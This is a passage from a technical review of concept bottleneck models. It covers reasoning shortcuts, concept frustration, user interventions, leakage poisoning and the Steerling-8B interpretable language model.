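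There are other shortcuts too. For each of the four true cases, two of the four possible concept lists give the right label, so 2⁴ = 16 encoders fit all the labels and 15 of them are shortcuts. One swaps the two concepts. Another merges cases, so that the first unit simply holds the label and the second is always 0. Marconato and colleagues count the solutions for any such task in the same way:

number of solutions = Σ_α 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data]

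Here g is a list of true concept values, α(g) is the list the encoder returns for it, and β is the rule. The term 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The count assumes that the picture determines the true concepts and that these determine the label. For XOR with three concepts, the count is 4⁸ = 65,536. More pictures don't reduce it, because these encoders already lead to the right label for every combination of concepts. If some combinations are missing from the data, the condition has to hold in fewer cases, so there are more shortcuts.

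*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. XOR treats its two inputs alike, so swapping them never changes a label. Extra requirements can break such symmetries. In the two-concept example, they reduce the number of solutions as follows:

| Requirement added to correct XOR labels | Solutions left |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
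| Different cases must receive different concept lists | 4 |
| The same concepts must also predict "both are present" | 4 |
| Each unit may depend only on its own true concept | 2 |
| Every picture has a label for c₁ | 1 |

A reconstruction loss, like that of a GlanceNet, pushes the model to produce different concept lists for different cases. Using the same concepts for a second task, predicting whether both are present, rules out the double inversion but not the swap, because this task is also symmetric in the two concepts. If each unit depends only on its own concept, the correct solution and the double inversion remain, and one picture with concept labels is enough to choose between them. Labelling c₁ in every picture also determines c₂, since c₂ follows from c₁ and the XOR label.

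### When labels alone fix the meaning

A CBM usually learns its label predictor as well, which leaves room for more shortcuts. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, considered the task of deciding whether the sum of two digits from 0 to 4 is odd. They count 64 shortcuts if the rule is fixed and about 100,000 if the model has to learn it. They also prove that a model that fits the labels as well as possible must have the intended concepts and rule if four conditions hold:

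- The picture determines the true concepts.
- The true concepts determine the label.
- No combination of a definite concept assignment and a definite rule fits the training labels, except those equivalent to the true one.
- The label predictor never becomes more confident by mixing two concept lists that lead to different labels.

The requirement that no other combination fits is hard to meet, and whether a model can meet it depends on the task and the data. "Equivalent" also allows the model to reorder the concepts and rename their values if the label predictor compensates, so the doubly inverted XOR model counts as correct. This is reasonable when someone will name the units afterwards, but not when a unit already called "striped chest" returns 1 for plain birds.

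The same limit applies to learning from pictures without any labels. In *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models*, Kong, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove that such learning can recover discrete concepts under certain conditions, including that the picture preserves all the information about the concepts and that no concept affects only a subset of what another affects. Even then, it doesn't determine the order of the concepts or the names of their values, so attaching a user's names still takes some labels.

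### How often shortcuts occur

Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic predictor on data containing every combination of concepts, until they had 30 nearly perfect models of each kind. All the models learned shortcuts on XOR with three concepts, and between 83% and 100% did on the sum of two handwritten digits. When the researchers forced each unit to depend only on its own true concept, none of the models learned shortcuts.

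Bortolotti and colleagues applied one digit recogniser to both digits, which rules out shortcuts for the sum but not for its parity (odd or even). The table gives F1 scores for a concept bottleneck model (CBM) trained without concept labels and for a model with the correct rule built in. Before scoring the concepts, the researchers matched each learned concept to the true one it fitted best.

| Task | CBM: labels | CBM: concepts | Correct rule: labels | Correct rule: concepts |
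|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Parity of the sum | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Class of a scene with 3D objects | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.25 |

These results agree with the theory. The models learned the right concepts when shortcuts were impossible, but otherwise scored well on labels despite learning poor concepts. They also tended to merge concepts, which suggests a bias toward simple solutions. For example, a model can predict parity by sorting the digits into just two groups.

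These are small tasks with known rules, and the models had no concept labels. When every combination of concepts is fully labeled, only the intended encoder fits the labels, so an ordinary CBM is much less likely to have this problem. But CUB and most other real datasets contain only some combinations, and a label doesn't determine which pixels the encoder uses.

### Labels, further tasks and a correct rule

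A few concept labels may not be enough to teach a model the intended concepts. Marconato and colleagues trained models to add two digits using only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, with both digits even or both odd. Without concept labels, the concept scores were close to zero. With some labels, two of the three methods still scored close to zero and the third scored 0.22. Combining the labels with a loss that encourages the model to use all the digits equally often raised two of the methods to 0.88 and 0.99.

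Training on a second task worked well where one was available. In another experiment with few digit pairs, models trained only to add had concept scores of zero, while models trained to add and multiply scored at least 0.98. However, it is difficult to find another task that depends on the same concepts.

On real driving scenes with 21 concepts, concept labels raised the concept score from 0.39 to 0.61, but the score for the car's actions fell from 0.71 to 0.68. Part of the earlier action score came from concepts with the wrong meanings, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the model became worse in a way that matters.

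Correct concepts don't guarantee a correct label predictor either. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a CBM on the parity task without any pairs in which an even digit came before an odd one, then tested it on those pairs. Without concept labels, the label score fell from 0.99 to 0.01. A model can fit the training pairs by subtracting the second digit's parity from the first's, but this fails when the order is reversed. With full concept labels, the score on the new pairs was still only 0.40. It reached 0.97 when they also trained the label predictor directly on true concept values, as independent training does.

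### Prototypes that a user can inspect

*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* describes a model that lets a user check and correct what a unit responds to. The model first cuts the picture into parts, such as the hair and nose of a face, and masks everything else. An encoder compares each part with stored example parts, called *prototypes*, and weights them by similarity. Each prototype has its own list of concept values, and the part takes its values from these weighted lists. The label predictor then receives these values as 0s and 1s.

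A user can print all the prototypes with their concepts. If only two prototypes have the concept "red", "red" means that some part of the picture resembles one of those two. Halfway through training, the model replaces each learned prototype with the closest real part from the training pictures, so users see recognisable images.

The prototype model loses little accuracy compared with an ordinary CBM. On celebrity faces, it scored 78.5% on concepts and 83.0% on the task, against 81.3% and 84.0% for the ordinary CBM. On the birds and on pairs of coloured digits, the two models were about equally accurate.

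The researchers also tested whether correcting the prototypes helps. They changed 30% of the 3s in the training labels to 1s and 30% of the 4s to 8s, so some prototypes became linked to the wrong digit. Removing these prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test pictures from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their concept lists raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. A person can make these corrections once for the whole model, without going through the training pictures. But a 3 labelled as a 1 is easy to spot, and the researchers didn't test whether people can find subtler errors among the 120 prototypes used for faces.

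The masking prevents the rest of the picture from influencing a part's concept values. The model lacked this protection on CUB, where it treated the whole photograph as one part. A prototype of a striped bird among reeds would then look reasonable even if the encoder had matched the reeds. More generally, the prototypes show what a part resembles but not which features made it similar, because a neural network still computes the similarity.

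### Conflicts with features that have no name

A concept missing from the list can also distort the units for concepts that are on it. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases by comparing a CBM's concept directions with unnamed directions in the latent space of the same pretrained network. They found the unnamed directions with a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each latent vector from a few recurring directions.

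One of their tasks was to detect sarcasm in news headlines. Positive and negative sentiment tend to exclude each other, but both increase with the intensity of the sentiment. If the concept list includes only the first two, intensity is a hidden feature that links them in the opposite way to their own relationship. The paper calls this *frustration*. For two concept directions q₁ and q₂ and an unnamed direction d, the condition is

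sign S(q₁, q₂) ≠ sign [S(q₁, d) · S(q₂, d)]

where S measures similarity. In the headline example, the left side is negative and the right side is positive. This isn't a logical contradiction, since all three relationships hold in the data. It indicates that the two listed concepts don't account for how they vary together.

S is not the ordinary angle between directions. Parisini and colleagues train an unrestricted network on the same task and weight each direction by how much it affects that network's prediction:

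S(u, v) = uᵀFv / √(uᵀFu · vᵀFv), where F is the average of p(1 − p) · ggᵀ

Here p is the predicted probability and g is the gradient of the logit with respect to the latent vector. The average covers examples near the decision boundary. Directions irrelevant to the task therefore receive little weight.

A hidden concept can also limit accuracy, as a simple case shows. Suppose the label is "yes" when the sum of a known and a hidden concept is positive. Let the known concept be normally distributed with variance 1, and let the hidden one equal b times the known one plus independent noise, also with variance 1. For b > −1, the best accuracy from the known concept alone is

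½ + arctan(1 + b)/π

This is 75% if the two are unrelated (b = 0), 81% if they reinforce each other (b = 0.5) and 65% if they oppose each other (b = −0.5). In 600 artificial datasets, CBMs were less accurate and estimated the known concepts less well when the hidden concepts opposed the known ones than when they reinforced them. Unrestricted networks did equally well in both cases.

In the headline task, adding intensity to the concept list reduced the measured frustration between positive and negative sentiment. In a task that separated gulls from terns, adding "solid wing pattern" also reduced the frustration between "white upperparts" and "gull-like shape". The directions of the original two concepts changed, so what a unit responds to depends partly on which other concepts are on the list.

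The evidence from real data is thin. Both differences only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), and Parisini and colleagues had chosen concepts they already knew would form a frustrated triple. The measure therefore responded to a missing concept that the researchers could name. Someone who doesn't know what is missing would get only an unnamed direction and have to work out its meaning.

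## Correcting concepts while the model is in use

In an intervention, a user overwrites a wrong concept value and the model predicts again. This depends on the bottleneck. For example, Koh and colleagues' multitask network has no bottleneck and predicts the species without using the concepts, so changing a concept doesn't affect the prediction.

### One correction, step by step

Suppose a bird of species A has a striped chest, a warm eyebrow and no crest, but the encoder returns 0.45, 0.9 and 0.7 for these concepts. The score is 0.45 + 1.8 − 1.4 − 1.5 = −0.65, so the model predicts B. The birder sees that there is no crest and replaces 0.7 with 0. The encoder doesn't run again, but the label predictor does, and the new score of 0.75 changes the prediction to A. Correcting either of the other concepts alone would not have been enough:

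| Concept | Predicted value | True value | Score if the birder corrects only this concept | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | 0.45 | 1 | −0.10 | B |
| Warm eyebrow | 0.90 | 1 | −0.45 | B |
| Crested head | 0.70 | 0 | 0.75 | A |

An intervention changes a number in the model, not anything in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the swelling value can make the predicted grade more accurate, but this doesn't mean reducing the swelling would improve the knee.

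The way a user's answer enters the model depends on what the concept's unit holds. If it holds a bit or a probability, the answer sets it to 0 or 1. A logit is harder to replace, because no finite logit corresponds to a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Koh and colleagues therefore use the unit's 95th percentile over the training data for "present" and its 5th percentile for "absent". If those are 2 and −6 for the crest unit, "no crest" sets it to −6. The choice of percentile is arbitrary, but it changes how strongly the correction affects the prediction. In a concept embedding model, the user's answer selects the "present" or the "absent" vector, but the network still computes that vector from the picture.

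### Knees and birds

An intervention curve shows how the task error changes as the user corrects more concepts. Koh and colleagues simulated the user's corrections with the labels in their datasets. For the knee X-rays, which are graded from 0 to 3, they corrected concepts in a fixed order chosen on validation data. Correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Most of the labels came from a single radiologist, so a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone. Koh and colleagues say that only careful studies with people could show this.

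The benefit depended on how they had trained the model. The independent model was slightly worse than the others without corrections but best once all ten concepts were correct, because its label predictor had learned from true concept values. Corrections also helped less with a linear label predictor than with a small neural network, although the two were about equally accurate beforehand. Koh and colleagues could not explain this difference.

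For the birds, they corrected related concepts together, so that one answer about wing colour set all the wing-colour units. They didn't correct a concept if the photograph didn't show the relevant part of the bird. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups in random order. The independent model again benefited most. The joint model that passes logits did not improve, but one that passes probabilities improved, though it started with a higher error.

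Correcting concepts can also increase a model's error. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, repeated the experiment on SkinCon, a set of skin images with concept labels from medical experts. In models trained sequentially or jointly, replacing predicted concepts with their true values raised the average error, regardless of the order in which concepts were corrected. They suspect that the concept list was too limited and that the models relied on leaked information. Correcting every concept reduced the error to zero on CUB but left it at about 29% on SkinCon.

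### Which concept to ask about first

Checking all 112 concepts for every photograph would take longer than looking the bird up in a field guide, so the order in which they are checked matters. Shin and colleagues compared several rules for choosing the next concept. The simplest picks the concept the model is least certain about, the one with a predicted probability closest to 0.5. In the sparrow example this is the chest, and correcting it does not change the wrong final prediction.

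Another rule estimates how much the answer would change the prediction:

(1 − ĉᵢ) · KL(ŷ if ĉᵢ = 0 ‖ ŷ) + ĉᵢ · KL(ŷ if ĉᵢ = 1 ‖ ŷ)

Here ŷ is the current set of class probabilities, and KL measures how far the new probabilities would be from it. Each possible answer is weighted by its probability under the model. If σ(s) is the probability of species A, the result is 0.094 for the crest, 0.028 for the chest and 0.024 for the eyebrow, so the first question under this rule is about the crest.

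On CUB, halving the species error took 43 corrections in random order but only 12 when the most uncertain concepts were corrected first. On SkinCon, the expected-change rule did best, although its advantage over random order was smaller. This rule must run the label predictor 2k + 2 times for k concepts, or 226 times for the birds, but the computation is usually a small burden compared with the expert's time. Shin and colleagues also found that a fixed number of corrections helped more when concentrated on the hardest pictures in a batch than when divided equally among all of them.

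In *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) scored each concept by a weighted combination of its uncertainty, its influence on the prediction and the cost of asking about it. Cost matters in medicine because a non-expert can spot a fracture or a support device on a chest X-ray, but other findings require a radiologist. The researchers set the costs at 1, 3 and 10 for easy, moderate and difficult findings. With only five questions, the method gained 5% to 10% over competing methods on birds, knees and chest X-rays. A greedy procedure that used the correct label to choose its questions still did noticeably better, which leaves room for improvement.

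One of their examples shows a weakness of simulated users. For a photograph of a bird with closed wings and its tail in shadow, the method selected wing shape and under-tail colour for the user to identify. With a fixed order, the user would have identified bill shape and wing colour, which the encoder could already infer from the picture. The method's choices were more informative, but a birder might be unable to identify those features from the photograph. The simulated user could because CUB's labels describe the species.

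### Practising corrections during training

Most CBMs never receive a correction during training. Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, argue that this is why the benefit varies so much between models. Their intervention-aware concept embedding model practises in each training step:

1. The model receives the true values of a random selection of concepts, about a quarter of them on average.
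2. A small network, the *policy*, picks up to six more concepts one at a time, and the model receives their true values too.
3. The loss compares the predictions before and after these extra corrections with the correct label. Mistakes after T extra corrections count 1.1ᵀ times as much, or 1.77 times for six.

The policy learns by imitating a greedy procedure that knows the correct label and picks the concept whose true value would make that label most probable. The trained policy can suggest questions to a user.

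Without corrections, the model was 78.0% accurate on CUB, compared with 79.0% for an ordinary concept embedding model. Correcting about a quarter of the concepts, chosen at random, raised its accuracy by around 10%, above that of every other model tested. After many corrections, it gained more from random choices of concepts than the ordinary model gained from choices made by a greedy procedure with access to the labels.

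Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found more leakage in this model than in CBMs or ordinary concept embedding models. They also warn that it responds more strongly to any correction, including a malicious one.

### Corrections that spread to related concepts

Models often mispredict related concepts together, and *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* notes that fixing them may take several corrections. Stochastic and latent class CBMs can reduce the number needed by updating the other concepts after each correction.

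In the earlier example of boldly marked and plain sparrows, confirming a striped chest raised the probability of a warm eyebrow from 0.5 to 0.74. Suppose the chest also starts at 0.5 and the crest is at 0, so the score is zero. Changing only the chest, as an ordinary CBM does, raises the score to 0.5. Changing the eyebrow too raises it to 0.98, but a mistaken answer about the chest would then also make the eyebrow probability wrong.

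The advantage depends on the data. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared intervention curves for several designs, including ordinary and stochastic CBMs, and found almost no difference between them on the AwA2 animal photographs.

Vandenhirtz and colleagues also describe a different way to save effort, in which a memory stores past corrections and reapplies them to similar pictures.

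### When the correction is wrong

All these methods assume that the user's answer is right. Shin and colleagues tested the common practice of entering 0 for any concept the user can't see, which breaks this assumption. They chose CUB photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing, but the error kept rising, to more than seven times its original level. A black tern whose wings are hidden still has black wings, so entering 0 for "black wings" gives the model evidence against the right species.

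Even an accurate answer can cause a model trained on species-level labels to make a wrong prediction. Most black terns in CUB have black underparts, but a few have white ones. Shin and colleagues found that corrections improved predictions for these few birds only if the user entered "black", the value for the majority. They warn that the same could happen with a concept such as race in a model that predicts people's occupations.

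Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, let the model decide when to ask. Each concept unit, and the label predictor too, has an extra output that means "defer to the person". A wrong answer costs 1, whoever gives it, and asking costs an additional λ. Deferring is therefore worthwhile if

P(model is wrong) > P(person is wrong) + λ

If the model has a 30% chance of being wrong about the crest and the birder has a 10% chance, asking the birder is worthwhile when λ is 0.1 but not when it is 0.25. The model learns these probabilities from training examples that include the person's answers. The original loss has no useful gradient, so training minimizes a smooth substitute with the same best solution.

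Pugnana and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 photographs with labels from real people, but assumed that people would always identify the concepts correctly. When the model was not penalized for deferring to people, the combined system reached 98.4% accuracy, and the model still made 81.6% of the final predictions itself. Accuracy was 91.9% if the model could defer only on the final label and 90.7% if it could defer only on concepts. With a high penalty for deferring (λ = 0.5), the full system's accuracy fell to 82.9%.

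On CUB, they used the annotators' recorded uncertainty to simulate fallible answers about concepts. With these answers, deferring on concepts brought no overall advantage, though it helped with one photograph of a sharp-tailed sparrow partly hidden by grass. The model deferred on five of the 112 concepts, and the answers corrected its prediction.

### Corrections as a test of the explanation

If a model uses its concepts as named, true values should usually improve its predictions. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn this into a measure called *intervenability*:

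intervenability = average of [L_Y(f(ĉ), y) − L_Y(f(c′), y)]

Here L_Y is the task loss, ĉ the predicted concept values and c′ the values after correction. In the sparrow example, correcting the crest raises the probability of the right species from 0.34 to 0.68. The loss falls from 1.07 to 0.39, so this correction contributes 0.68 to the average.

A result near or below zero is a warning sign, as in Koh and colleagues' knee model with too little weight on the concept loss. But a low result can also have harmless causes. Correction can't help a model whose concept values are already right, and it can't help much when the concepts are only weakly related to the label. The label predictor may also handle exact 0s and 1s badly because it has only received the encoder's less certain values.

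Deliberately wrong values make the test more informative. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) argues that a model that largely bypasses its concepts should gain little from correct values and lose little from incorrect ones. On CUB, true values helped a concept embedding model less than an ordinary CBM. The paper's own design, which aims to reduce this bypassing, gained almost as much as the ordinary CBM. The paper rightly calls the property being tested responsiveness, since the test doesn't measure leakage directly.

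Passing the test shows only that the label predictor responds sensibly to the values it receives. A model can pass even if its encoder relies on the wrong part of the input, because a correction replaces the encoder's output. For example, if a "striped chest" unit responds to reeds, the birder's 1 or 0 overwrites the value the reeds produced.

Nor does passing show that the named concepts decide the prediction, since the hybrid that Espinosa Zarlenga trained with 500 unnamed units passes too.

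The test is also too easy on CUB, where a user who supplies all 112 species-level labels has almost supplied the answer.

### Making ordinary networks correctable

Laguna and colleagues also developed a way to correct a network that has no concept layer, using a small set of pictures with concept labels. The method has three steps:

1. Train a *probe*, q, to predict the concepts from the network's latent vector z.
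2. When a user supplies concept values c′, search for a new vector z′ that is close to z but from which the probe predicts c′.
3. Run the rest of the network on z′.

The search in the second step minimises

λ · L_C(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′)

where L_C is the concept loss, d is the distance between the vectors and λ sets the balance between them. Suppose the probe's logit for "crest" is 3z₁ + 4z₂ and currently equals 2. The smallest change that lowers it to −3 moves z by 0.6 down the first coordinate and 0.8 down the second, a total distance of 1.

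Koh and colleagues had pointed out that even a probe that predicts a concept well doesn't show how to change that concept alone. If the two coordinates also encode the eyebrow, the edit changes the eyebrow too. The network may also not use the direction that the probe found. To address this second problem, Laguna and colleagues fine-tune the layers after z so that the edited vectors lead to the right label. On chest X-rays, the fine-tuned networks benefited more from corrections than CBMs did. Users can correct these networks through concepts, but the predictions still depend on the whole latent vector, so they lack the bottleneck's guarantee that only the concepts determine the label.

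### Corrections on unfamiliar pictures

Corrections would be most useful when a picture is unlike the training data, for example a noisy X-ray that a radiologist can still read. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, 2025) found that many of the more accurate models fail in this case. They added black and white specks to test pictures and then corrected the concepts. Even with every concept correct, a concept embedding model remained much less accurate than on clean pictures.

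They call the cause *leakage poisoning*. When a birder confirms a crest, the label predictor receives the "present" vector that the network computed from the noisy picture. The noise corrupts the extra information that helps on familiar pictures, and no correction removes that corruption. Side channels have the same problem, but an ordinary CBM doesn't, because each corrected unit holds the same constant as it would for a clean picture.

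Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a minimum standard, *bounded intervenability*. After a user corrects some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that uses only those concept values and not the image.

Their own model, MixCEM, splits each concept's vectors into a fixed part and a part that depends on the picture. For "present", the vector is

cᵢ⁺ = c̄ᵢ⁺ + (1 − H(p̂ᵢ)) · rᵢ⁺(x)

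where c̄ᵢ⁺ is the same for all pictures, rᵢ⁺(x) carries the extra information and H(p̂ᵢ) is the uncertainty of the concept prediction in bits. At a predicted probability of 0.95, the extra part keeps 71% of its strength. At 0.6 it keeps only 3%, so a correction supplies almost exactly the fixed vector. Noisy pictures tend to make concept predictions less certain, which is why this works. Training also removes the extra parts at random and rewards the model for predicting correctly from the fixed vectors alone.

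On clean pictures, MixCEM's accuracy was within about two points of the best concept-based model on each task. On noisy animal photographs with only a tenth of the usual concepts, corrections brought its accuracy up to about 48% above that of an ordinary concept embedding model and 41% above that of the intervention-aware one. MixCEM usually met the minimum standard, but it fell short on CIFAR-10 and sometimes on the celebrity faces, possibly because of errors in those datasets' concept labels.

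A dataset by Koh and colleagues tests how models handle a change of background. They pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. Without corrections, a standard network got the species wrong 62.7% of the time, and the CBMs between 48.2% and 49.6%. In a version with an incomplete concept list, MixCEM was more than ten percentage points more accurate than the intervention-aware model once all the listed concepts had been corrected.

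MixCEM doesn't always regain its full accuracy when the concept list is incomplete. It also can't fully block the poisoning when the picture is too poor for even the user to recognise the concept. Its protection depends on the encoder becoming uncertain, so if an unfamiliar background leads to a confident mistake, the corrupted part of the vector keeps most of its strength even after the user corrects the concept.

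## Language models with a built-in concept layer

Most of the models described so far make one prediction per picture, from a fixed list of labels. A language model that writes text makes a prediction at every *token*, which is a word or part of a word, and chooses among roughly 100,000 tokens each time. A one-page answer takes several hundred predictions, and each needs its own explanation.

No short list of concepts covers everything a language model needs to predict the next token. Suppose the text so far is "The sparrow has a striped". The concept "bird anatomy" makes "chest" and "breast" more likely than "engine", but it doesn't help the model choose between "chest" and "breast". That choice may depend on which word the text used earlier. At other positions, the next token depends on grammar, spelling or an open bracket, and the subject may change to tax law a paragraph later. A user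 would have to list every subject people write about, and would still have no concepts for most of the small words.

### From classifying text to writing it

Early concept bottleneck models for text did only classification. In Text Bottleneck Models, for example, GPT-4 chose the concepts and labelled the texts with them, and a linear predictor computed the class. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) builds the concepts into the language model itself. One layer has a unit for each named concept, and a final linear layer computes the output from these units. The method doesn't query another language model to label training texts or classify new ones, which made it possible to train on classification datasets with over 500,000 texts. The paper also extends the method to text generation.

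Another language model, ChatGPT, still supplied the concepts, which for news articles were categories such as world, sport, business and technology. Knowing that an article is about sport is enough to classify it but helps little in predicting its next word. *Concept Layers* (2025) also criticizes the design for remaining specific to one task, having concepts only in the last layer and relying on an outside language model to supply them.

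Steerling-8B removes the first of these limitations. It is a general-purpose language model with 8 billion parameters and tens of thousands of named concepts. The company Guide Labs trained it from scratch and released it in February 2026.

### Naming 33,000 concepts automatically

Nobody could label a language model's training text by hand. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the technical report on Steerling-8B, describes an automatic pipeline called Atlas:

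1. Mistral-Small, an open language model, read 44 million short passages and gave each about 10 to 15 tags for its subject, purpose, tone and so on. This produced 14 million different tags.
2. A clustering program sorted the tags into 80,000 groups by meaning, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" ended up together. It discarded about 17,000 incoherent groups. Mistral named the rest, and merging near-duplicates left over 33,000 concepts.
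3. A smaller model learned to assign these concepts from 2.3 million of the tagged passages. It then labelled about 11 billion passages, or 1.5 trillion tokens.

The final list has 33,732 concepts. Guide Labs supplied about 126 of them in fixed lists that cover tone, references to demographic groups and categories relevant to alignment. The rest came from the clustering. Users of Steerling-8B can therefore choose among named concepts, but they didn't specify those concepts themselves.

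To check the labels, Guide Labs had a language model rate how strongly each concept was present in its passage, from 1 to 5. The original tags averaged 3.62, and the concepts derived from them averaged 3.50. The smaller model's labels, the kind Steerling-8B learned from, averaged 2.94. Guide Labs counted any score of 2 or higher as a success, although the rating instructions define 2 as a minimal connection or surface-level mention.

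The judge was again Mistral, which had also written the tags and named the concepts. People who rated tags and concepts for samples of 50 passages gave scores about 0.4 points higher, so the judge's scores were not too high there. But Guide Labs relied on the judge alone for the smaller model's labels.

### Adding up the score of a token

Steerling-8B starts with a *transformer*, the standard network for language models. At each position in the text, the transformer produces a latent vector h of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model computes the score of a token y directly from this vector, as h · W_y, where W_y is a list of weights for that token. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

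h = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ + Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ + ε

The first sum covers the named concepts. Each has an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1, which depends on the text, and a learned direction Kᵢ, which doesn't. The second sum covers 101,196 *discovered* concepts, which the model learned without labels. The residual, ε, is whatever remains of h. Because the last step is linear, the token's score splits in the same way:

score of y = Σᵢ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σⱼ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

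A user's vocabulary covers only the first sum. In the final model, at most 32 named and 128 discovered concepts are active at any position, so a person can read the list for a single token. Here are invented totals for the sparrow sentence:

| Part of the score | "chest" | "breast" |
|---|---|---|
| Named concepts | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Discovered concepts | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Residual | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 10.0 | 9.2 |

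Guide Labs notes that the three parts add up to exactly h. In normal use, removing the concept layer would therefore leave every prediction unchanged. Because ε is defined as the remainder, the sum would equal h even if the concepts had random directions and random names. The residual is a side channel, so the strict bottleneck's guarantee does not apply to the named concepts.

An earlier version, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), came closer to a strict bottleneck because its output layer received only the two sums, without a residual. The discovered concepts still had no names in advance, so a user's vocabulary covered only part of the score.

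### Training the concepts to carry the prediction

Since the architecture lets everything pass through the residual, training has to move information into the concepts. Steerling-8B's loss has four terms. One is the usual loss for predicting missing tokens. (Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which fills in blanked-out positions in blocks of 64 tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right.)

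The concept loss compares the named concepts with the automatic labels. A label applies to a whole passage and doesn't show which words express the concept, so the model combines the activations k_t of all the passage's tokens:

P(concept is present) = 1 − Π_t (1 − k_t)

Token activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 combine to 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.93. But 150 tokens with activations of 0.02 each combine to 0.95, so the loss can be low even when no token clearly expresses the concept. The loss also treats every unlabeled concept as absent, although Atlas records only the concepts it finds and never confirms that a concept is absent.

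The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to capture the information in h that the named concepts miss. The independence loss penalises correlations between the two groups so that they don't encode the same information. Like concept whitening, it removes only linear dependence.

Guide Labs took two further measures that affect what the output layer learns to use. They randomly dropped the residual during training, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later. They also replaced predicted concept values with the labels, as in Koh and colleagues' independent training, to limit leakage. They did this always at first, then about half the time, and reduced the share to zero in a final stage of 150 billion tokens, because no labels are available when someone uses the model.

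### What share of the score comes from concepts

Guide Labs measures the concepts' share of a token's score as

(|named| + |discovered|) / (|named| + |discovered| + |residual|)

where each entry is the total for that part. The average on held-out text was 0.876. This counts both kinds of concept, so the share of the named ones alone is lower.

As with other side channels, the residual can determine the outcome even when its share is small. In the table above, concepts supply 90% of the score for "chest", but they add the same amount to the score for "breast", so the residual alone makes "chest" the more likely word. Large contributions can also cancel. If the named concepts add 5, the discovered ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the measure gives concepts a 91% share, although the net score comes entirely from the residual.

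Removing the residual is a more direct test. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that this had only a small effect on several benchmarks, which is good evidence that the two kinds of concept together carry most of what those tasks need. But in most benchmarks of this kind, a model chooses among a few given answers, so the results may not show what the residual contributes to fluent writing.

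Training without a residual makes the concepts' share 100% by construction. In a test with a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, it also lowered accuracy from about 36% to 31% on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text. The model was clearly worse at predicting text throughout training, too. Guide Labs kept the residual because of this loss in capability.

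### The cost in capability

To find out whether concepts limit a language model's performance as it grows, Guide Labs trained four families of models. Two generated text from left to right and two used diffusion, and one of each pair had a concept layer. The backbones ranged from about 10 million to 5 billion parameters. Guide Labs compared the best loss each family reached at a given amount of computation and concluded that the concept layer imposes a small performance penalty that stays constant with scale.

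This comparison is well designed, because the models within a pair differ mainly in the concept layer. But the smallest models with concepts were at a disadvantage, because the concept layer made up about 89% of the parameters of a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone, compared with about 4% for Steerling-8B. Guide Labs acknowledges that this exaggerates how steeply the models improve with scale. The largest target compute budget for the concept models was also only 31 times the smallest, while Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computation as the largest.

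The extrapolation worked fairly well. A curve that Guide Labs fitted only to the smaller models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72, so the model gave the correct tokens roughly 10% less probability than predicted. No version of Steerling-8B without concepts exists, so any estimate of how much the concepts worsen performance at full size remains an extrapolation.

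Guide Labs also compared the model with other open models on seven benchmarks of common sense, knowledge and mathematics:

| Model | Training computation relative to Steerling-8B | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 |

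According to Guide Labs, Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the other models on average and beats those trained with similar amounts of computation. An exception is LLaDA, another diffusion model, which used about twice as much computation and scored ten points higher, mainly because of its results in mathematics and general knowledge. The models also differ in their training data, so the table can't isolate the concept layer's effect on performance.

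Some of Steerling-8B's weaknesses had other causes. After the main training run, it scored only 29.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where random guessing scores 25%. Guide Labs traced this to a schedule that blanked out too much of the text late in training. The final training stage blanked out less text and raised the score to 46.4%.

### Whether the names fit

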